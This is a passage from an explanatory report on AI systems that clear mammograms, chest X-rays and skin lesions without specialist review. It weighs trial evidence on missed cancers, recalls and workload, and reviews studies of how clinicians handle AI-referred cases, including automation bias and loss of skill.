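The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the interval, an 18% increase, is just inside that margin. In absolute terms, they could rule out an increase of more than about 3 interval cancers per 10,000 women.

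Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that removing a reader from most exams and adding the AI did not cause a large increase in interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret, because sensitivity improves with every additional cancer found, whether or not finding it helped the woman. Based on the published rates, AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers than double reading, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused harm.

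MASAI's low-scoring group is the relevant one for a programme that wants to clear exams without any reader. A radiologist read every exam in that group and could catch cancers that the AI had scored as low risk, so the interval cancer rate includes the benefit of that reading.

### AITIC and the change from two readers to none

AITIC used the same version of Transpara in Córdoba, Spain, and gave it more authority. Between March 2022 and January 2024, the trial assessed the exams of 31,301 women under two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the AI strategy, exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's marks. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the main results, and OncoDaily's summary, published under the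 same title, gives more of the counts.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 | −63.6% |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% |
| Recalls that found a cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% | None |

The researchers had set a limit of 5% on any relative increase in recalls. The confidence interval for the increase was 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above the limit, so the strategy failed this test. It led to about 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers found.

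An increase in recalls is surprising for a strategy that clears almost two thirds of exams. PRAIM's calculation had predicted 15% fewer recalls. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of AI triage, most of them simulations, and found an average fall of 11%. A simulation removes the false alarms among cleared exams and leaves radiologists' decisions on the rest unchanged. But radiologists in AITIC made new decisions on the rest while seeing the AI's marks, and they recalled about 15% of those women.

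The marks are the most likely cause. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) studied the same programme when radiologists used the marks but still read every exam. According to figures Sossavi and colleagues compiled from that study, the recall rate was 6.1% with the marks and 5.4% without them. Córdoba also recalls a woman if either reader asks for it. In Germany, a consensus meeting can overrule a single reader, which may be why PRAIM's safety net did not raise recalls.

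A programme could use AI to clear exams without showing its marks, or the reverse. It would then detect fewer additional cancers and make fewer additional recalls than if it did both.

### The women whose exams the AI cleared

The AI strategy cleared 19,917 women, but two radiologists also read every exam independently under the standard strategy, according to the registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. If either radiologist suspected cancer, the woman had further tests, even if the AI strategy had cleared her. Through these readings and tests, the researchers found that 11 of the cleared women had cancer.

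The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only the standard strategy found 24. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were on exams the AI had cleared. The other 13 were on exams that two radiologists read with the AI's help and dismissed.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with its software to 54 missed without it. The equivalent of the 54 is 24, which still favours the AI strategy. But the standard strategy was better for the women with the 11 missed cancers, who are not the women who gain from the AI strategy.

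In 10 of those 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, which suggests that these cancers were hard to see. A single radiologist reading the cleared exams, as in MASAI, would have found about six of the 11 on average. That would have required 19,917 readings, or about 3,300 for each cancer found.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were on exams that used digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin image slices. Based on the published percentages, the AI cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and 10,760 ordinary mammograms. It missed roughly 1 known cancer per 1,000 cleared exams with tomosynthesis and 1 per 5,400 with ordinary mammography. The rate for ordinary mammography is close to the 1 in 5,800 from PRAIM, which used only ordinary mammograms.

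These numbers are small, but an earlier simulation supports the same conclusion. Sossavi and colleagues list a Swedish study of 14,772 tomosynthesis exams in which clearing about half would have reduced the cancers found from 127 to 121, or about 1 missed cancer per 1,200 cleared exams. A programme that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on a miss rate measured on ordinary mammograms.

The AI strategy's gains in detection also came mostly from ordinary mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall stayed about the same, while the workload fell by 65.5%.

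The AI cleared 4.4% of all 252 cancers (95% confidence interval about 2% to 8%). As in PRAIM, the true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out cancers that everyone missed. AITIC cannot compare the strategies on interval cancers either, because every woman received both strategies. A cancer that only one strategy caught went on to treatment, so it could not later appear as an interval cancer that the other had missed.

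### Deaths, repeated screening and exams that stay unread

None of the four studies measured breast cancer deaths, which screening is meant to prevent. Deaths are much rarer than interval cancers and usually come years after diagnosis, so detecting a difference would take a very large trial and long follow-up. Interval cancers are a reasonable early substitute, but only MASAI compared them between groups.

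Pooling the existing studies would not fill the gap. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI's detection results with those of two other prospective studies, one where AI replaced a reader and one where it assisted a single reader. Detection increased by 13% on average, but the confidence interval ran from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The review advises against using the average because the studies addressed different questions.

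None of the four studies followed women through several rounds in which the AI cleared their exams. A woman who attends German screening every two years from 50 to 69 has about ten exams. If the software cannot recognise a certain kind of slow-growing tumour, it may clear her several times, whereas different radiologists might read her exams in different years. But a growing tumour should look more suspicious two years later, and Vara's software uses earlier images when it has them. How these effects balance out is unknown.

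Radiologists' performance might change too. In AITIC, radiologists read the harder exams with AI, while the screening programme continued to double read every exam without AI. No study has measured how well radiologists read after a year or more of seeing few clearly normal mammograms.

PRAIM and AITIC could count cancers on exams the AI cleared only because radiologists had read those exams too. If no radiologist reads an exam, a missed cancer is found when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, and nobody would notice a badly taken image. The AITIC researchers therefore call for automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring before any programme adopts their strategy (Radiology Business, *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*).

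If a programme that screens every two years had begun leaving exams unread in September 2026, as soon as Vara was certified, it could not fully count the interval cancers from even its first month until late 2028.

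## Chest X-rays and skin lesions cleared without a specialist

ChestLink received a European certificate to clear chest X-rays on its own in 2022, before Vara's mammogram reader had permission to report alone. DERM, which assesses close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions, already discharges some NHS patients without a dermatologist reviewing their case. Both have to rule out more than a mammogram reader does, and "normal" is harder to define for a chest or a patch of skin than for a screening mammogram.

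### Dozens of diseases behind one "normal"

Radiologists read a screening mammogram for one disease, but a chest X-ray can show pneumonia, a tumour, heart failure, a collapsed lung or a broken rib, and a normal report implies that all of them are absent. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, ChestLink looks for 75 abnormalities and writes a report only if it finds none. If each of 75 checks raised a false alarm in 1% of healthy people, independently of the others, only 47% of healthy people would pass them all. Real false alarms overlap, so more would pass, but each added disease still reduces the share of healthy people whose X-rays the software can clear.

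An AI that performs well on average can also miss many cases of a particular condition. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* tested one AI on X-rays from an emergency department. The AI found every fracture and every collapsed lung, but only 60% of cases of fluid around the lungs and a third of lung nodules, which are sometimes cancerous. Its negative predictive value for nodules was still 98.9%, because few patients had one.

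Radiologists don't agree on what counts as normal. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that a normal X-ray for a young, healthy person may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. Some studies count any old scar as an abnormality, while others count X-rays as normal if they are "unremarkable", meaning they have minor findings that need no action. In an NHS evaluation by Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, the AI flagged 112 of 458 X-rays that radiologists considered normal. It flagged some because of nipple shadows, which was plainly a mistake, and probably others because of old rib fractures, which are real but which a radiologist may see no reason to mention.

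A chest X-ray correctly read as normal can still be misleading. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

### High-confidence normal reporting in Denmark

A developer limits the AI to reporting the plainest cases by setting the clearing threshold so low that almost every abnormal X-ray scores above it. The AI then clears far fewer X-rays, because faint disease can look much like harmless variation.

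Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested autonomous reporting on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Three chest radiologists labelled each image and found 1,100 abnormal X-rays, 617 of them with critical findings, and 429 normal ones. The AI recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and 99.8% of the critical ones. It correctly cleared 120 X-rays, which is 28% of the normal ones but only 7.8% of the total. Among outpatients, who are healthier, it cleared 11.6% of all X-rays, according to RSNA (2023), the North American radiology society that published the study.

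The original hospital reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. The remaining 27.7% overstates how often radiologists overlooked disease, because the abnormal group included unremarkable X-rays and radiologists often leave harmless findings out of a report. On critical findings, which are a fairer test, the hospital reports missed 39 of 597 and the AI missed one of 617. But the AI achieved this by flagging 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays, and flagging the same number at random would have caught about 91% of the critical cases.

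The AI cleared 130 X-rays, ten of them wrongly. The only critical miss was in a patient with cloudy patches in the lower lung. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023) reports that a CT scan five hours after the X-ray showed the disease. A false "normal" would have delayed the diagnosis by hours at most, provided doctors still ordered the CT scan. The other nine X-rays had less serious findings, some of which a radiologist might have left out of the report.

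In 2024 the Danish group repeated the test with a looser definition, counting unremarkable X-rays as safe to clear. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 730 of 1,961 X-rays met it. With sensitivity kept at 98% or more, the AI correctly cleared 24.5% to 52.7% of these, or about 9% to 20% of all the X-rays. It made fewer critical misses than the radiologists did in their reports, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's symptoms into account, which the AI does not do. He concludes that an AI reporting alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist, because the same number of misses would do more harm.

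Smith (2023), writing with colleagues at the London company behold.ai and two hospital trusts, estimated that software could report 20% of X-rays as normal with high confidence. That matches the upper end of the second Danish study, though the estimate comes from a company that sells the software. The NHS took 7.9 million chest X-rays in the year to April 2022, so 20% would be about 1.6 million.

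### How much the patients change the result

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The table shows seven of them, with shares calculated from the counts in the review.

| Patients | X-rays | Abnormal | Cleared by the AI | Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared |
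|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33.3% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 11% | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Preventive check-ups, Moscow | 575,549 | 45% | 54.8% | 0.1% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 20,944 | 61% | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,529 | 72% | 8.5% | 0.9% |
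| Hospital and GP patients, UK | 3,887 | 85% | 15.0% | 0.4% |

Coverage usually falls as disease becomes more common, because there are fewer normal X-rays to clear. A hospital therefore cannot expect as much coverage as a visa centre. The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but 99.9% of its normal results were correct because almost everyone was healthy.

The Moscow result looks the best but calls for the most caution. It includes no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe unless every X-ray the AI flagged was counted as abnormal. That would also explain why 45% of people at preventive check-ups had an abnormal result, compared with the usual range of 1% to 20% given in the review. Vasilev led both the Moscow study and the review.

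The review's average coverage of 42.3% is not much use for planning either. It gives equal weight to datasets of 810 and 1.3 million X-rays. It also uses 28% for the Danish study, which is the share of normal X-rays cleared, and 53% for a Dutch one. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the Dutch study, estimated a 15% reduction in reporting work. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective.

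### ChestLink since 2022

Oxipit, the Lithuanian company that developed ChestLink, first runs the software on a hospital's past X-rays to see how it would have performed there. Before certification, ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites under radiologists' supervision, according to MedImaging. Oxipit says ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

The most detailed results come from primary care in Oulu, Finland, where *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) compared ChestLink with radiologists on 9,579 X-rays. ChestLink correctly cleared 1,692 of them (17.7%) and wrongly cleared nine. Four patients had a slightly enlarged heart, four had slightly cloudier lungs than normal, and one had a little fluid around a lung. None of these findings was critical, but slight cloudiness can be an early sign of infection,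 so some may not have been harmless.

The radiologists' original reports called 4,451 of the X-rays normal, and a second, joint reading raised the number to 4,644, a change of far more than nine cases. A hospital that checked ChestLink against single reports would mostly measure how radiologists differ on minor findings.

Much less is public about ChestLink's work without supervision. According to Oxipit, Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands introduced the company's software in phases. In March 2026 the German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose Oxipit after comparing three vendors on more than 700 cases. Oxipit (2026) announced that the institute bought triage and pre-filled reports for radiologists to complete, which is the prepared-report tier rather than the autonomous one. Vasilev and colleagues found no large studies of how to fit ChestLink or its competitors into a national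 health system. Nash and colleagues explain that UK law still requires a human to sign every report. The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

### How DERM decides whom to discharge

In England, GPs can refer patients with suspected skin cancer to an urgent pathway. Only about 6% of these referrals turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. In many areas, dermatologists assess photographs remotely (teledermatology), and DERM fits into that service.

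A trained staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, then assigns one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, two precancerous conditions, atypical mole or benign. It chooses the most dangerous label whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. In an example from *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), a lesion is probably a harmless wart-like growth but also crosses the melanoma threshold, so DERM labels it melanoma.

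The company set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas, which usually grow slowly and rarely spread. If all of a patient's lesions get the benign label, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice on when to seek help again. Otherwise a dermatologist reviews the case.

As with COBIx, written rules first determine which cases DERM can assess. They exclude lesions that are ulcerated, too large for the lens, hidden by hair or tattoos, or on the palms, soles or genitals. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, which partly explains why estimates of DERM's effect differ. In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England expects it to discharge around 30% of cases, while Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*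 (2026), estimate that it would discharge about half of the patients it assesses.

The label "benign" has the same problem as "normal". A lesion that isn't cancer may still need treatment, and DERM recognises only a few harmless types. Dermatologists told NICE that patients with non-cancerous lesions might simply move from the urgent waiting list to the routine one.

### Cancers among the lesions labelled benign

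The largest dataset comes from Skin Analytics. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for the company, covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. It includes final diagnoses for 90,236 lesions. The last column of the table is calculated from the sensitivities.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | Sensitivity | Missed, approximately |
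|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including the earliest stage | 1,889 | 96.9% | 59 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 114 |

The negative predictive value for all skin cancers was 99.5%, so about 1 in 200 lesions that DERM classified as benign was cancer. For the German mammography software, the rate was about 1 known cancer per 5,800 tagged exams. Most of the difference comes from prevalence, since nearly 11% of the lesions with a known diagnosis were cancers.

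A dermatologist also reviewed every lesion in this dataset, so these misses did not necessarily delay anyone's treatment. Without that review, DERM would have cleared these lesions. As in the mammography studies, the count excludes cancers that both the AI and the human reader missed.

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) compared DERM with teledermatology on lesions that included 67 cancers. DERM missed four, all basal cell carcinomas, and teledermatology missed two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

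*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions assessed with DERM at a Manchester-area hospital trust. A reviewing dermatologist picked out four lesions that DERM would have discharged and that proved to be cancer, one squamous cell and three basal cell. DERM also labelled an invasive melanoma as a precancerous condition, but that label still sent the patient to a clinic.

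In the same study, sensitivity was 95.3% for DERM and 88.5% for dermatologists. The dermatologists' "misses" were cancers that they had not listed as the first diagnosis, but they had ordered a biopsy of every one, so they missed none of these cancers in practice.

Reviewers overrule DERM far more often than they find cancer. In Thomas and colleagues' study of two NHS trusts, the second reader overturned 734 of the newer version's 1,783 proposed discharges, and nobody found a cancer among them. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 270 of the 734. For the older version, which had proposed 1,561 discharges, the second reader's objections led to 12 cancers being found. Thomas and colleagues, several of whom worked for Skin Analytics, concluded that the second read could be dropped.

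Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in their commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, doubted the finding of zero missed cancers. When the newer version was introduced, the share of referrals with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. A software update cannot halve the number of patients who have cancer, so they suspected that many diagnoses were still pending when the study ended. In a published *Response*, the DERM team accepted part of the criticism about missing outcomes but said it did not substantially undermine the results. Later company data partly support both sides, since sensitivity stayed high but some cancers were missed.

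### NICE's conditional approval

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital (2025) announced in March that it was using DERM to discharge patients with benign lesions without a review by its dermatology team. DERM is certified in Europe as a Class III medical device, the highest risk class.

NICE's committee first recommended more research, but in May 2025 it allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years, with or without a second read by a human, while the company collects evidence. The conditions include regular monitoring and, for people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data, a review by a health professional. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, adding a second read would raise this to about 98%.

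NHS England advises hospitals to start with a second read and move to autonomous use once they are confident in their own procedures. Skin Analytics, which lists 25 NHS partners, estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. If 6% of those referrals were cancers and three quarters were eligible for DERM, the trust would also lose the chance to catch about 13 or 14 cancers that DERM missed.

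A direct comparison with teledermatology would show how many of those cancers a dermatologist would have found. In March 2026 NICE moved that comparison from essential to supporting evidence, according to its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*.

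## How clinicians handle the cases the AI refers

Leibig and colleagues' mammography simulation and most tests of learning to defer combine the AI's answers with clinicians' recorded answers on past cases. This assumes that clinicians will decide referred cases as they would without the AI.

### The respiratory failure experiment

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The study used 45 case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together, so for every patient the clinician had to decide separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics (which remove excess fluid) and steroids.

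Each participant treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored every patient for all three conditions. A random half of the participants saw all the scores. For the others, the software withheld scores likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the experiment tested people's reactions and not a real referral rule. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time. The results for those 28 decisions were:

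| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the score prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference between 62% and 55% accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. For these patients, a missed treatment may well be the more harmful error.

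Jabbour and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate an opinion either way. They may also have given more weight to the conditions whose scores were shown, because those came to mind more easily. An experiment that withheld all three scores for a patient could help separate these explanations.

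The increase came almost entirely from the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work. Their rate of missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%, while the rate among the 78 who had used one rose from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. Profession probably doesn't explain the difference, because the rate rose by 10 or 11 percentage points both for physicians and for nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

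The survey took participants about 20 minutes, and no real patient was at risk. They all treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the later increase. The AI also kept showing its other scores, whereas a mammogram reader has only one main question to answer.

### Deferral messages in a simpler task

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that people classified photographs more accurately when told that an AI had deferred the decision to them. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred because its confidence was too low. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers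 think the message made people concentrate harder.

Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average, even though half of the guesses were right. With no deferral message, a wrong guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. Even without seeing the guess, people tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so a right guess changed fewer answers.

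*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related problem in which people misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect cancer because of the same faint shadow, the AI's opinion adds little evidence, but the radiologist may treat it as independent confirmation.

Both experiments suggest that hiding the AI's doubtful guess is better than showing it, but they differ on the effect of telling people that the AI has deferred. The wildlife task involved one judgement per photograph, and Bondi and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which could improve even if people missed more animals. They doubt that their results would hold for other data or for people with more expertise. The experiment with clinicians is therefore the better guide for a hospital.

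When an AI system handles some cases autonomously, clinicians learn something about the remaining cases just from receiving them, even if the system adds no comment. For example, if the software reports the clearly normal mammograms itself, the radiologist knows that it did not clear any of the exams on the reading list. No experiment has tested how radiologists respond to that knowledge alone.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

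Some systems show the AI's opinion with the referred case, which risks automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product that radiologists trusted less might influence them less.

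*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested how false AI alarms about bulging arteries in the brain affected readers' ratings. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false alarms. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

In breast screening, the more worrying effect of AI on radiologists is false reassurance. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read 758 mammograms, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Half of the women had cancer. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. After seeing the AI's result, they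 changed only six individual readings from normal to suspicious but 168 from suspicious to normal, including 57 readings of women who had cancer.

Radiologists can also reject good advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested an AI as the second of two readers, using past mammograms from 45,602 British women. Pairs of clinicians arbitrated the cases that needed it and overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had flagged. Of the cancers that later surfaced between screening rounds, the human first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4%, but only 8.8% remained flagged after arbitration.

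Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of the overruled cases. In 36 of these, the AI had pointed to the wrong place, so the clinicians had good reason to doubt its marks even though the women did have cancer. In most of the other 48, the AI had marked the cancer correctly. Giving clinicians the final decision therefore doesn't ensure that they will use what the AI has found.

### A smaller and harder caseload

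In the earlier example of 10,000 exams, radiologists read only 4,000 after triage, and those exams contain 14.5 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6. They also take longer to read on average, since PRAIM's radiologists spent less time on exams tagged as normal.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. A common explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

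In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where about 1% of exams showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 exams in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% on average. The two readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

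The readers in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study showed a similar shift without AI. On the list where half of the women had cancer, they found 81% of the cancers, while the radiologists who originally read the mammograms in routine screening had found 61%. But the readers' specificity was lower, at 67% compared with 98%. Among 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women, they recalled 75 more of those with cancer and 118 more of the healthy women than the original radiologists had. The readers also lacked the earlier images and patient histories that the original radiologists had, which probably lowered their specificity.

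Going by these studies, radiologists reading a triaged list should find a larger share of its cancers and raise more false alarms. But raising the prevalence from 6 to 14.5 cancers per 1,000 probably has a small effect. Evans and colleagues inserted cases to raise the prevalence in their clinic from about 3 to 10 per 1,000, and considered this change too small to affect the radiologists' reading. Knowing that the AI did not clear an exam could affect radiologists more than the prevalence does. This knowledge, along with the AI's marks, may have contributed to the extra recalls in AITIC.

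The opposite effect could occur if a programme has a radiologist read only the exams the AI scores as low risk. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to become less sensitive when reading such a list, which in the example would contain one cancer per 3,000 exams.

The referred exams are also harder. Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study in which AI and radiologists shared the reading, told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists made more mistakes on the exams about which the AI was uncertain. Radiologists won't necessarily miss more cancers after triage, because in the example 58 of the 60 cancers were in exams that they read both with and without it. Triage changes the mix of healthy women's exams more, because it removes the ones that are easiest to recognise as normal.

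A radiologist's statistics can therefore worsen even if the radiologist makes the same decisions as before. Suppose a radiologist wrongly suspects cancer in 6.6% of all healthy women but in only 2% of those the AI would clear. After triage, the false-alarm rate among the remaining healthy women is about 13.6%. False alarms have fallen from 656 to 536, but a manager who looked only at the rate might conclude that the radiologist had become careless.

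### Fatigue and loss of skill

Studies of people watching for rare signals, starting with radar operators in the Second World War, found that detection drops after about half an hour. A list of the harder exams that an AI refers might tire radiologists sooner. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for such a drop among 360 readers who examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Cancer detection did not fall over 200 exams read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Recalls fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

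Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe an earlier Norwegian study in which detection fell slightly, by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, over the first 100 exams. The English readers chose when to take breaks, and most of their exams were plainly normal, so their results may not apply to sessions made up only of referred cases. Triage could raise recalls by shortening sessions, since readers recalled more women near the start of a session.

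Evidence on whether using AI weakens doctors' skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors detected adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they had worked with AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational and covered several centres, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, so something other than AI may have caused the fall.

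*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill after AI was removed. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The study could not rule out a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors.

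In both studies, AI assisted doctors who still did every examination. An autonomous tier instead removes the easy cases, so radiologists would keep practising on difficult mammograms but lose practice with ordinary ones. Trainees might be affected most, because they still have to learn how much normal breasts vary. Nobody has measured this effect in radiologists.

### Designing the handover

The simplest precaution is to hide the AI's opinion on a referred case until the clinician has made a decision, and this seems to lose little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which the best policy was to automate the confident cases and pass the uncertain ones to people with the AI's prediction shown. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases, and people made less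 effort when they saw a confident prediction.

A designer can still show confident abnormal findings, as the safety net in Leibig and colleagues' scheme does. An alert that appears only after a radiologist calls an exam normal cannot persuade the radiologist to dismiss a suspicious finding, which was the most common change in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study. However, radiologists may come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, much as the clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment may have treated a missing score. They may also dismiss correct alerts, so the software should mark the exact area it flagged and let them compare that area with earlier images.

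Mixing some cleared exams back into the reading list would keep radiologists in practice with normal mammograms and make a referral weaker evidence of cancer. If the programme in the example returned a random 600 of its 6,000 cleared exams, prevalence on the list would fall from 14.5 to about 12.7 per 1,000. Reading those exams once, at 39 seconds each, would take 6.5 hours. Returning many more would use up the time saved and might lead radiologists to miss cancers again because they are rare on the list.

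Inserting exams with known cancers would address those misses more directly. Airport security already adds images of simulated weapons to screeners' work, and Evans and colleagues suggest routinely inserting mammograms to check radiologists' performance. Their study showed that a hospital can do this without radiologists noticing, but it did not show that doing so improves detection. No trial has tested either kind of mixing alongside an autonomous tier.

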